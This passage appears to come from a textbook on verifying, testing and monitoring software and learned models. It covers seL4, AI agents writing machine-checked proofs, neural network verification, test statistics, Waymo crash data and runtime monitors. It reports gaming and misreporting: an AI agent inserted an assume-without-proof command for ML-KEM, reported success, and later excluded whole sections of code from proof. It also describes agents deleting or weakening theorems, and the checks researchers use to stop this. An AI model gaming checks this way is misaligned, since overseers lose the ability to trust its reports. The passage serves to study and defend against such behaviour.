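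The researchers found no protocol bugs in the three prototypes. This is good evidence that the proofs worked, because the researchers searched specifically for such bugs, and known bugs in mature unverified systems are often in the protocols. But three prototypes are a small sample, and they did not look for bugs in the operating system or hardware. The seL4 project cites similar evidence from testing for CompCert, a C compiler with its own correctness proof. After about six CPU-years of random testing, testers had not found any program that CompCert's development version compiled wrongly, though they had found such errors in every other compiler they tested.

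The 16 bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found were concentrated in connecting code that was typically only a few hundred lines long. Their testing tools for this code detect 13 of them. An office with a verified payment program should therefore put much of its testing into the code that connects it to the identity service and the bank. A monitor can check some of the remaining assumptions while the system runs.

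Engineers can shrink the trusted base but not eliminate it. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* explains that on some architectures a tool now verifies the compiler's output, so the compiler no longer has to be trusted. The proof still assumes that the hardware works and that about 340 lines of assembly and 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct. Another seL4 proof shows that secrets do not leak, but it does not cover leaks through timing.

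### Security software written and proved by AI agents

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a much cheaper way to produce verified code. At the German security company secunet, AI agents wrote security software in SPARK, a subset of the programming language Ada that is suited to formal analysis. The tool GNATprove checked the code and returned errors for the agents to fix. The agents ran first on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and then on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. A human supervisor gave high-level direction and reviewed the results, but wrote none of the code or proofs.

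GNATprove proved 49,280 obligations for about 78,000 lines of code. For most modules, the proofs establish only that the code is free of run-time errors, such as reading past the end of a list. For some, they establish the stronger property of functional correctness, meaning that the code computes what a mathematical model specifies.

| Part of the collection | Proved functionally correct | Proved only free of run-time errors |
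|---|---|---|
| Established cryptography | SHA-2 and SHA-3 hashing, AES encryption, X25519 key exchange | Ed25519 signatures |
| Cryptography meant to resist quantum computers | None | ML-KEM, ML-DSA, FrodoKEM, XMSS, LMS/HSS* |
| Network protocols | None | IKEv2, TLS 1.3 with a chat client, SSH |
| Certificate authority | Reading of incoming data | Signature code |
| Hash map (a lookup table) | All of it | – |

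*For LMS/HSS there is also a proof that a signature made with a fresh key passes verification.

A person wrote the hash map and its specification, and the hash map accounts for about a tenth of the obligations. None of the network protocols has a proof that the protocol itself is correct or secure. A proof of this weaker kind would show that the payment program never crashes, but the program could still pay unverified people.

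Philipp reports a defect that formal proof did not catch in the agent's code for FrodoKEM, a method for agreeing on secret keys. FrodoKEM comes in several sizes, but the agent's encoder always packed two bits into each number, which is right only for the smallest size. GNATprove proved every obligation, and the code passed the test cases for the smallest size. Tests with known answers for the larger sizes exposed the error.

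The other defect involved SSH, a protocol for secure remote login. In the standard, each session key is a hash of several values, including K, H and X, in that order. The agent swapped H and X. All the obligations passed, and the opening exchange with another computer seemed to work, because it depends only on H. The first encrypted packet then failed against OpenSSH, a widely used independent implementation.

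In both modules, the agent had proved only that the code was free of run-time errors, so its proofs did not cover the order of the values or the number of bits. A fuller specification could have exposed both mistakes if its author had read the standard correctly.

The agent also cheated. When it could not prove some obligations for ML-KEM, it added a command that makes GNATprove assume a statement without proof, then reported success. A human reviewer noticed, and Philipp banned this use of the command in the agent's instructions. The agent then began marking whole sections of code as outside the proof. That marking has legitimate uses, for example in code that handles network connections, so Philipp relied on human review instead of banning it outright.

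Philipp estimates that this approach needs 20 to 40 times less human time than verification by hand, but the evidence is thin because it comes from one module and one developer. A junior developer took about six weeks, or 240 hours, to write a comparable version of FrodoKEM and prove it free of run-time errors, while supervising the agent took about six hours. That gives a ratio of 40, which Philipp lowers to 20 to allow for reviewing and for preparing the agent's instructions. Philipp calls the comparison "illustrative only", and it doesn't measure the effort of proving functional correctness.

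### AI agents and proof assistants

*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) shows that general-purpose coding agents can write difficult proofs. The researchers removed the proofs from the core of Iris, a Rocq library for reasoning about programs that run several tasks at once, and had Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.7, write new ones. It proved all 4,257 lemmas (intermediate theorems), 79% of them on the first attempt. It also proved all 318 lemmas in another library, where earlier AI provers had managed about one in eight.

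Memorisation probably doesn't explain this. Apart from trivial cases, the new proofs differed from the published ones, and the agent also proved 72 lemmas that nobody had yet proved in Lean. People had made its task easier, though, by choosing the definitions and dividing the work into lemmas known to be provable.

*RAIN* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 theorems drawn at random from existing Rocq projects. With ten tries each, OpenAI's Codex proved 96% using GPT-5.4, and Claude Code proved 93% using a DeepSeek model. Results were worse on the harder material in *ProofCoder* (Afonso, Lynce and colleagues, 2026), which selected 280 difficult proof obligations from C programs and the Linux kernel. The best agent proved 60%. Some of the rest may be unprovable, because nobody had established that all the obligations were true.

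A proof assistant rejects invalid steps, but an agent can still get a file accepted by deleting the theorem or replacing it with an easier one. Kan and colleagues therefore checked automatically that no lemma had been deleted or changed. Zhou and colleagues did the same and also rejected new axioms, which the proof assistant accepts without proof. These checks prevent the kind of cheating that Philipp had to catch by hand.

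Agents have also helped verify whole systems. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, Paraskevopoulou (2026) guided Claude Code through a 7,800-line proof for one stage of a compiler. The proof took about 96 hours. A related human proof, which the agent used as a template, had taken several months.

The largest example is xv6, a small operating system. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used Claude Code to verify its 6,657-line kernel in 102 days. The proof is about the compiled program, so it doesn't depend on the compiler being correct. The proof is 1.6 million lines long, but nobody has to read it because the Rocq proof assistant checks it. The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the formal model of the processor, which the proof assumes is correct.

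The 102 days are not directly comparable with seL4's 20 person-years. Kaashoek and Zeldovich could build on Iris and an existing model of the processor, while the seL4 team had to develop many of its own tools. Kaashoek and Zeldovich were also heavily involved in the design, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. The xv6 proof covers only safety properties. One of its theorems is that if a user types "echo hello world", the system can print only "hello world" or certain error messages. A system that printed nothing would also satisfy this theorem, just as an office that never pays anyone complies with rule A.

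Even so, these results make it likely that proofs will be practical for many more programs. Writing and reviewing the specification will then be a larger share of the work.

### Which rules and systems suit proof

Rule A suits proof well, because it is a safety property about payments that the program controls. Rule D does too, if conventional code makes the decision. For rule B, engineers can prove that the software never loses an application or gets stuck, but they can only assume that a caseworker will eventually open the file. Rule C is a poor fit, because the gap in approval rates depends on who applies as well as on the code. A proof would need assumptions about future applicants, and these could be wrong.

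Proof is best suited to small programs that have a precise specification and can do serious harm if they fail. The office can put the four operations of the payment program in a separate component, make sure that money can leave only through it, and verify that component instead of the whole website. The proof of rule A then covers every caller, because it does not depend on who runs the operations or in what order. The caller could even be an unpredictable AI agent, as long as it cannot alter the component or record a passed identity check itself.

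### What a change does to the guarantee

A proof applies to one version of a program, so after a change the guarantee lapses until someone proves the new version compliant. If the office adds an operation for urgent payments, the engineer has to show that it preserves I and J and pays only when V(x) is true. The existing operations need no new proof unless the new operation requires another invariant, in which case the engineer has to show that they all preserve it too.

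The work needed to re-prove a program after a change can vary widely, as it did for the seL4 kernel. A simple new system call took a day to design and write, and less than a week to prove. A different change affected less than 5% of the code but broke many invariants, and proving the kernel again took about a person-year. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) report that the team still kept the proof up to date as the kernel evolved over almost a decade.

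AI agents may greatly reduce the work of proving programs compliant. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built around a small language model that proved up to 77.6% of a set of theorems from seL4. The office could run the proofs automatically whenever someone changes the code, and block the release if any fail.

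Changes outside the code are easier to miss. Suppose the identity service stops comparing photographs and returns "match" whenever the name and date of birth agree. The payment program has not changed and its proof still passes, but the office may now be paying impostors.

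## Proving and testing learned models before deployment

Suppose the benefits office replaces its income rule with a model trained on past decisions to choose which applications to approve. The proof of rule A still holds, because the payment program pays nobody without a valid identity check, however the application was approved. Rules C and D concern the approvals, so the office has to check the model.

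### Why the code says so little

A reviewer who reads the rule "approve if income is at most the limit" knows which applicants it approves. The code of a neural network instead multiplies the inputs by stored numbers (the weights), adds up the results, typically replaces negative sums with zero, and repeats this for each layer. The same code could approve everybody or nobody, depending on the weights.

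A training program, not an engineer, set the weights by adjusting them in small steps until the outputs roughly matched past decisions. Each decision depends on many weights, which usually affect many other decisions too, so nobody can look up the part that deals with widowed applicants, for example. Invariants are also hard to find. Engineers could state that everyone in the payment queue has a valid identity check because they had designed the queue that way, but a trained network has no comparable design.

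Once training ends, a neural network's weights stay fixed. The network is then an ordinary mathematical function, so engineers can calculate limits on its output over a whole range of inputs.

### Bounding a network's output

Let x₁ be the income an applicant declares and x₂ the income the employer reports, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1. ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. A tiny network computes a fraud score y:

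> h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
>
> h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
>
> y = h₁ + h₂

The office wants to prove that y never exceeds 1. The simplest method, interval arithmetic, works out a range for each quantity in turn:

1. Both x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ lie between −1 and 1.
2. ReLU removes the negative values, so h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 1.
3. Their sum y therefore lies between 0 and 2.

This is correct but too loose. For y to reach 2, x₁ would have to exceed x₂ by 1 while x₂ exceeded x₁ by 1. The intervals lose the connection between h₁ and h₂. Splitting the inputs into two cases restores it:

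- If x₁ ≥ x₂, then h₂ = 0 and y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1.
- If x₁ < x₂, then h₁ = 0 and y = x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1.

The two cases cover every possible input, so y never exceeds 1.

Straight-line bounds can sometimes give the same result without a split. For any z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2, so h₁ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 and h₂ ≤ (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2. Adding these cancels x₁ and x₂ and leaves y ≤ 1. But the lines are not exact. At z = 0 the line gives 0.5, while ReLU gives 0, and such errors can build up from layer to layer until the final bound is useless. Verifiers therefore often start with lines and split only where the result is too loose.

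### Why splitting can take exponential time

Every ReLU whose input could be positive or negative may need a split. With k of them, there are up to 2^k combinations, or about a thousand for k = 10 and 10^30 for k = 100. In the fraud score, only two combinations matter because h₁ and h₂ depend on the same difference. But if a larger network contained 50 copies of the fraud score, each with its own pair of inputs, and a later layer mixed their results, all 2^50 combinations (about 10^15) could occur, because each pair's difference could be positive or negative regardless of the others.

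A verifier can often rule out many combinations at once, but no known method always avoids exponential growth. One reason is that a network can encode a logic puzzle. For example, one condition in the puzzle might be "a or b or not c", where each variable is 0 for false or 1 for true. ReLU(c − a − b) is 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds, so the sum of such terms counts the failed conditions. Other ReLUs can detect inputs strictly between 0 and 1, since x − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero only when x is 0 or 1. Proving that the count never reaches zero when every input is 0 or 1 means proving that the puzzle has no solution. Every known method for such puzzles takes exponential time on the hardest ones.

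Transformers, the networks behind most language models, add another difficulty because they multiply pairs of numbers that both depend on the input. If q and k lie between 0 and 1, then qk ≤ q and qk ≤ k, but either bound can be much too high. For q = 0.9 and k = 0.1, the product is 0.09 and the bounds are 0.9 and 0.1. An earlier method always used the same bound. In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) use the smaller of the two, which they write as q − ReLU(q − k) so that they can apply existing methods for ReLU. On ten models that classify the sentiment of a text, this gave tighter results for most of the 1,400 tasks, though it took longer. They still describe transformer verification as being at "a very early stage".

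### What the best tools can prove

An annual competition compares verification tools on standard problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools on 3,373 problems in the main track. Each problem consists of a network, a property (a range of inputs and a condition on the output) and a time limit. A tool must either prove that the condition holds for every input in the range or find a counterexample.

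The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with splitting. It proved 1,982 properties, found counterexamples to 1,182, and left 209 problems unsolved. Vibecheck, which researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with Claude Code, came second, solving 3,108 problems. The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on some of the benchmarks.

| Task of the networks | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
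|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding aircraft collisions (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Classifying sentences (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Classifying images (VGG16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Classifying images (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Classifying images (vision transformers) | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Recognising traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

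A network's size alone doesn't determine how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN solved all 18 problems for VGG16, the largest network, with 138 million parameters, but failed to solve 77 of 200 for transformers about two thousand times smaller. Some of the VGG16 problems allow only a single pixel to change, which leaves far fewer possibilities to check. The transformer problems allow every colour value in the image to change by 1/255, and the team that proposed them, which also develops α,β-CROWN, had removed those that a simple method could solve. Each transformer problem had a limit of 100 seconds, so more time might have settled some of the 77.

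These transformers are tiny, with two or three layers, and classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. Language models commonly have billions of parameters, so proofs of this kind are far from covering an AI agent.

Designers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. One such network in the competition classifies 83.5% of its test images correctly. For 66% of the images, a verifier could prove that the answer is right and stays right when each colour value changes by up to 2/255. When its designers trained a network of the same type for changes of up to 8/255, it classified only 57% of the images correctly, and the verifier could prove robustness for 35%.

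### When the verifier is wrong

The verifier is part of the trusted base, but verifiers can be wrong. In the competition, Ladner and colleagues recorded 955 incorrect results for Agate, 94 for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum and one for α,β-CROWN, counting both invalid counterexamples and false proofs. Agate's developer traced invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug. False proofs are more dangerous because they could lead the office to deploy a model that breaks the rule.

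False proofs are also harder to catch. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they learn that a proof is false only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. On the vision transformer benchmark, ACT reported that all 200 properties held, while α,β-CROWN could prove only 123. No tool found a counterexample, but the α,β-CROWN team, which built the benchmark, had removed nearly all the problems with known counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues warn that this benchmark may fail to expose unsound tools, so ACT's result is weak evidence that all 200 properties hold.

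The competition tests the tools themselves with problems whose counterexamples are deliberately hard to find, and with logic puzzles whose answers the organisers know. Four tools solved all 100 puzzles, which have up to 100 variables. In the longer term, the organisers want each tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check, much as a proof assistant's kernel checks proofs about conventional software.

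Rounding can also undermine a proof. Many verifiers reason about exact numbers, but computers round the results of their calculations, so an output very close to a limit can fall on one side of it in the proof and on the other in use. The organisers had to settle on one software version and processor type for checking counterexamples so that borderline results were at least repeatable. An office would have to allow a safety margin or verify the network as it runs on the office's own machines.

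### Robustness is not equal treatment

Many of the competition's problems concern robustness around one input. If f is the network's decision and x₀ a test input, the property is:

> For every x in which no value differs from x₀ by more than ε, f(x) = f(x₀).

Rule D has a different form. Write an application as (z, e), where e is the applicant's ethnicity and z is everything else. The property is:

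> For every z and all ethnicities e and e′, f(z, e) = f(z, e′).

A robustness result covers only the neighbourhood of one applicant, so it does not prove Rule D, which covers every applicant. Robustness around 100 past applicants does not show how the model would treat the next one. The change from e to e′ may also be larger than ε allows.

No useful model can be robust everywhere. If a model's score varies smoothly with income, and the model approves some people and refuses others, there must be a boundary where almost identical applicants get different decisions. The law often creates such boundaries. If the income limit for a single applicant is 1,200, the office must approve someone with an income of 1,200 and refuse someone with 1,201, so a model that gave both the same decision would break the law.

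Self-composition works for networks as well as conventional programs, and the new version of the competition's specification language allows properties that apply the same network more than once. Some problems already compare two inputs, for example by requiring that a larger input never give a smaller output. α,β-CROWN proved all 194 properties in a benchmark of database and video-streaming networks that includes such comparisons.

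A learned model that uses ethnicity as an input will often break rule D, even if ethnicity has little effect. Suppose the model approves anyone with a score of at least 0.50, and one ethnicity adds 0.01. Applicants who would otherwise score between 0.49 and 0.50 are then approved only if they have that ethnicity. The simplest repair is to remove ethnicity from the inputs. The model then receives identical data for two applicants who differ only in ethnicity, so rule D can be proved without bound propagation. As with conventional software, the proof doesn't cover postcodes or other inputs that track ethnicity.

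Free text is harder, because it is unclear which changes to a letter would alter the writer's ethnicity and nothing else. The safeNLP benchmark faces a similar problem with a legal rule that a chatbot must disclose that it is not human when someone asks. The researchers collected such questions and generated rewordings. They turned each sentence into 30 numbers and drew the smallest box around the results. The tools then had to prove that a small network classifies every point in the box correctly. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck decided all 1,080 cases, which also include medical questions, and 662 boxes contained a point that the network misclassifies.

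Neither result shows whether the chatbot complies. A misclassified point may not correspond to any sentence a person could write. Even if the network classifies every point in the box correctly, someone could ask the question in words that fall outside it. The small network also only recognises the question, and a different system has to answer it truthfully.

Rule C is even further from robustness because it depends on how often each kind of application arrives, which a proof about possible inputs doesn't cover. The office can instead run the model on a random sample of applications and estimate the gap. If the sample has 1,000 people in each group and shows the 7-point gap from the earlier example, the 95% margin of error is about 4.3 points. The long-run gap could be anywhere from 2.7 to 11.3 points, so the test can't settle whether it exceeds the limit of 5. Reducing the margin to 1 point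 would take roughly 18,600 people in each group.

### What a clean test result shows

Suppose the office runs n tests and finds no failures. Let p be the true probability of failure in each test. If the tests are independent, the probability that all of them pass is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

> (1 − p)^n = 0.05
>
> n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3
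>
> p ≈ 3/n

The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, which holds when p is small. After 300 clean tests, for example, the bound is about 1%. If the true failure rate were higher, the chance of 300 passes in a row would have been less than 5%.

If the office kept ethnicity as an input, it could test rule D this way by taking 10,000 random applications, changing the recorded ethnicity in each, and comparing the two decisions. If no decision changes, the bound is 3 in 10,000. With 200,000 applicants a year, that still allows about 60 people whose decision depends on their ethnicity. One failure would raise the bound to about 4.7 in 10,000 and prove that the model breaks rule D.

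The test cases must also be independent. If the office makes 10,000 of them by slightly altering 100 real files, it has much less evidence than the formula suggests. The test cases must also resemble those the model will process once deployed, when people who profit from its failures will look for inputs that cause them. A fraudster who discovers that an odd payslip format gets every claim approved will use it repeatedly, however rare it was in the test sample. Good test results are also misleading if a system can detect a test and behave differently during it, as Volkswagen's emissions software did.

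### How far a driverless car must drive

The number of tests becomes a serious obstacle when failures are rare. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock asked how many miles it would take to show that driverless cars are as safe as human drivers. They used an American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. Setting 3/n equal to that rate gives their figure of n ≈ 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would need more than 12 years to drive that far.

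A car that is safer than the average human driver would often need more than 275 million miles of testing to demonstrate this. A car only as safe as the average human driver would have three deaths on average over that distance, so it would have only a 5% chance of finishing without one. A car with half the human death rate would have a 22% chance, and one with a tenth of it a 74% chance. If a death does occur, the car has to drive much further to reach the same confidence. Kalra and Paddock found that some comparisons would take hundreds of billions of miles, and concluded that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before the cars go on sale.

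Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has since come close to that distance. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that by mid-2026 the company had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. Waymo could collect that much evidence only by putting its cars into service, so the result doesn't refute Kalra and Paddock's conclusion about testing before release.

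*Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) reports Waymo's claim that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes over 271 million miles than human drivers would have had. Combined with the 82% reduction, this implies roughly 185 crashes, compared with about 1,025 for human drivers. Chance might change the 185 by around 14% in either direction, which is far too little to explain the difference.

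The comparison depends on the estimate for human drivers, which is 1,025 crashes in 271 million miles, or 3.8 per million. RAND's *Driving to Safety* put the national rate in 2015 at 78 injuries per 100 million miles, or 0.78 per million. Waymo's baseline is nearly five times as high, probably in large part because city streets have more crashes per mile, though the definitions also differ. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that Waymo crashed less often than human drivers. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68%, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

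The same mileage is much weaker evidence about deaths. At the national rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have about three fatalities in 271 million miles. Even a record with no deaths would fall just short of the 275 million miles needed. Waymo's cars probably do have fewer fatal crashes, given their lower injury rate and the company's own figure of 95% fewer serious crashes, reported in Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026). But this inference assumes that whatever prevents ordinary crashes also prevents fatal ones. A car could avoid hundreds of minor collisions in town and still have a rare fault that kills someone at high speed.

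Wrongful refusals by the benefits office are much more common than road deaths, and the office can test its model on thousands of old files in an afternoon. It can therefore learn a good deal before deployment, provided someone knows which decisions on those files were right.

### When the world changes

Tests measure performance on cases like those they contain. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system handles in use and those in its tests or training data. One of the traffic-sign networks in the 2026 competition got 96.5% of German signs right, but only 88.2% of Belgian signs and 81.5% of Chinese ones, even though the researchers had removed types of sign missing from the German data.

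A shift can multiply the failure rate even if the model and the rules stay the same. Suppose the office's model makes errors on 20% of applications from seasonal workers and 0.1% of all others. If seasonal workers make up 1% of the test sample, the overall error rate is 0.3%. If a bad summer then raises their share to 30%, the rate becomes about 6%. A larger test sample from the previous year would not have predicted this, but separate results for seasonal workers would have revealed the weakness.

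Waymo's crash rates vary by city. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found rates 76% below those of human drivers in Phoenix, 71% below in Los Angeles and 35% below in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) reports that Austin was an exception to the pattern. Some of this variation may come from differences between the cities' human drivers, but the variation is still a reason not to apply an average to a new city.

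Unusual road layouts can cause problems for driverless cars within a familiar city too. Sataua reported that Waymo paused driverless freeway rides nationwide in November 2026, after repeated incidents in construction zones led California regulators to intervene. Waymo's cars had driven hundreds of millions of miles, but most were on ordinary streets and provided little evidence about freeway construction zones.

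Formal verification can cover a shift in inputs if engineers can describe it. In one competition benchmark, a second network generates slanted versions of a handwritten digit, and verification tools must prove that a classifier recognises all the versions within a set range. Six tools decided all 72 cases, proving 64 and finding counterexamples to 8. The proofs cover only the slants that the second network can generate, not smudged ink or an unfamiliar way of writing a 7. For a similar proof, a benefits office would have to describe next year's applications in similar detail, including the effects of laws not yet passed.

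### When the model changes

Retraining can change every weight in a network, so an updated network usually needs a new proof from the beginning. In the payment program, by contrast, the proof for one operation often remained valid after another operation changed. A new proof for a small network takes little time. α,β-CROWN typically needed only a few seconds for each property of the aircraft networks, while the proofs took from seconds to days when researchers first verified those networks. For larger models, the office may not have had a proof even before the update.

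The office also has to test the new model from the start, because 10,000 clean results for the old model do not bound the new one's failure rate. It can rerun the same applications overnight, but only if its developers have not used them to improve the model. If they adjust the model until it passes those 10,000 cases, the cases are no longer a random sample of what it will face, and the 3/n bound does not apply. The office then needs fresh applications for the final test.

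Road miles are hard to replace after a software update. Waymo changed its software while accumulating its 271 million miles, so the total covers a series of versions. Using it as evidence for the newest version assumes that no update made the cars more dangerous, but a rare fatal fault could go unnoticed for tens of millions of miles.

Comparing the old model with the new one can narrow the search. If the office runs both on the same 10,000 applications and 40 decisions change, caseworkers can examine those 40. For small networks, a verifier could try to prove that the two models' scores never differ by more than a set amount. Both methods require the office to know that the model has changed. If it rents a model from a supplier, the contract should fix the version or require notice of updates. Otherwise, the office may be relying on tests of a model it no longer uses.

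## Monitoring a running system: what can be detected

The benefits office can prove its payment program correct and test its approval model, and still break its rules after deployment. For example, the identity service may attach a reply to the wrong person, or a supplier may update the model without notice. A monitor checks events while the system is running, so it can detect some breaches that proofs and tests missed.

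### Building a monitor

Engineers usually generate a monitor automatically from a specification. Leucker and Schallhart explain how this works for linear temporal logic (LTL), a language for rules about the order of events. Software translates the formula into a finite state machine, which changes state as events arrive. For rule A without the two-year limit, the machine for one applicant has three states. The table shows the next state after each event.

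| Current state | Identity check passed | Check withdrawn | Payment sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No valid check | Valid check | No valid check | Breach |
| Valid check | Valid check | No valid check | Valid check |
| Breach | Breach | Breach | Breach |

The machine starts with no valid check. Once it reaches "breach" it stays there, because no later event can undo an unlawful payment. The monitor doesn't have to store the trace, because the current state is all it needs to process the next event. To cover the whole office, the monitor runs one copy of the machine for each applicant and uses the reference number in each event to choose the right copy.

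The events can come from logging instructions in the office's software or from a separate program that reads network traffic. A monitor that runs on the same computer as the system can change the system's timing, so engineers can run the monitor on separate hardware where timing is critical.

### Three verdicts

An LTL formula describes infinite traces, but a monitor has seen only a finite trace u. Leucker and Schallhart therefore use three verdicts:

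- False: no continuation of u satisfies the rule.
- True: every continuation of u satisfies the rule.
- Inconclusive: some continuations satisfy the rule and others break it.

They also set two requirements for monitors, which these verdicts meet. Impartiality means a monitor reports true or false only if no continuation could change that verdict. Anticipation means it reports true or false as soon as every continuation leads to that verdict.

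Anticipation can give the office an early warning. Suppose it must decide within 30 days and give applicants ten days' notice first. If the office has not sent the notice when day 21 begins, it cannot lawfully decide before day 31, which is too late. The monitor should report false on day 21, ten days before the missed deadline would show.

The next table follows one application, with "?" for inconclusive.

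| Day | Event | Rule A | Rule B, this application | Rule B, all applications | 30-day deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Application received | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| 5 | Identity check passed | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| 20 | Check withdrawn | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| 31 | None | ? | ? | ? | False |
| 40 | Application approved | ? | True | ? | False |
| 41 | Payment sent | False | True | ? | False |

For this application, rule B becomes true on day 40. It could not have become false earlier, because no finite trace can break a liveness property. For all applications together, rule B never gets a verdict. The verdict can't be false, because the office could still decide every open application, and it can't be true, because someone could apply tomorrow and never get a decision.

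The monitor needs clock events to report the missed 30-day deadline on day 31. Without them, it would detect the breach only when the approval arrived on day 40.

The monitor's verdict on rule A stays inconclusive until day 41. If the office could not withdraw a check, the monitor could have reported true on day 5, because no later payment to this applicant could break the rule. *Towards Partial Monitoring* (2021) describes monitors for safety properties as able to report only a violation or an inconclusive verdict, but this simpler version of rule A is an exception.

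Leucker and Schallhart also describe a version with four verdicts, which splits "inconclusive" into "presumably true" and "presumably false". For rule B, the verdict is "presumably true" if no application is waiting and "presumably false" otherwise. A busy office always has applications waiting, so its monitor would show "presumably false" nearly all the time. A list of open applications sorted by age would be more useful.

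### Which rules a monitor can decide

A rule is monitorable if, whatever has happened so far, the monitor could still reach a definite verdict. Formally, every finite trace u has a finite continuation v such that the verdict on uv is true or false. Rule A is monitorable because an unlawful payment always remains possible. Rule B for all applications is not monitorable because its verdict stays inconclusive whatever events arrive.

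Some monitorable rules are not safety properties. Leucker and Schallhart show this with an abstract formula, which could describe a case that each day is paused at the applicant's request, under review, decided or deleted. The rule is that the case must stay paused or under review until the office decides it, unless the pause lasts forever. A decision satisfies the rule and an earlier deletion breaks it, so a definite verdict is always possible. But if the case stays under review forever, the office breaks the rule even though there is no particular day on which the breach occurs.

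A monitor can therefore miss breaches of a monitorable rule. For a single application, rule B is monitorable only because the monitor can report true; it can never report false. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, 2019) treats monitorability as a spectrum, in which more rules qualify if the monitor has to guarantee less. An office that wants to catch breaches should ask specifically whether the monitor will report every one.

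### Checking one trace instead of all of them

A model checker checks whether T ⊆ P, while a monitor checks only whether one trace t belongs to P. Monitoring is much easier than model checking when the specification is a nondeterministic automaton, a state machine in which one event can lead to several next states.

To check one trace, a program keeps a list of the states the automaton could be in and updates it after each event. For an automaton with 40 states, the list has at most 40 entries. To check all traces, a model checker may have to consider every list that some trace could produce, and there are up to 2^40 of these, or about a trillion.

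Leucker and Schallhart report that checking whether one automaton's traces all belong to another's is PSPACE-complete, and every known method for such problems takes exponential time in the worst case. They report that checking one trace is NLOGSPACE-complete, so a computer can do it in polynomial time with very little working memory. Generating the monitor can still take a lot of computation, but engineers usually do it only once.

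But the monitor provides less information than a model checker. It can't check for loops in which the program never decides an application, because it usually has access to only a few of the program's variables. Even if their values repeat, the program may be in a different state and about to decide.

A monitor needs only a system's events, so it can work on a black box, a system whose inner workings outsiders cannot inspect. The office can therefore monitor a model it rents from a supplier. It can also monitor the assumptions behind a proof, for example by comparing the reference number in each reply from the identity service with the number in the request.

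Information about the system can help a monitor reach a verdict sooner. *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) describes monitors that consider only the continuations a model of the system allows. For example, if engineers have proved that the payment program never pays on a closed file, a monitor can report that rule A is true for an applicant as soon as the office closes the file. Without the proof, the monitor could not rule out a later payment.

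### Why one trace cannot establish rule D

Suppose Dara belongs to an ethnic minority and has an income of 1,300, and the software refuses her application. The software might be a program that refuses everyone with an income above 1,200, or one that refuses everyone from Dara's minority, whatever their income. Both programs produce the same trace for Dara, but only the first complies with rule D. A monitor that reads only this trace must give both programs the same verdict, so it can't determine whether the office complies.

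Watching many applicants can help detect unequal treatment if two of them match. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* gives the example of a bank monitor that looks for two recent applicants from different groups who have the same credit score but received different decisions. Such a pair proves unequal treatment only if the bank based its decisions on the score alone. Benefit applicants rarely match in every respect except ethnicity, and even if two do, the benefits office may have changed its income limit between their applications.

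If the monitor can call the model, it can repeat the pre-deployment test on each new application by changing the recorded ethnicity and comparing the two decisions. This works only if the model gives consistent answers to the same input, and matching decisions show only that the change made no difference for that pair of inputs.

### Estimating rule C as decisions arrive

If rule C covers only the decisions already made, a monitor can check it by counting them. *FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that does this. The user writes a condition such as "the difference between the two groups' approval rates exceeds 0.05", and the tool raises an alarm whenever the condition holds over the whole history or over a recent period.

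FairMon was tried on the Google Play Store's content moderation decisions for December 2025. Software made over 90% of the decisions on Italian and English content throughout the month. For German content the share often fell below 80%, but it approached 100% at weekends. The monitor detects the difference but not its cause, which might be a shortage of moderators who speak certain languages.

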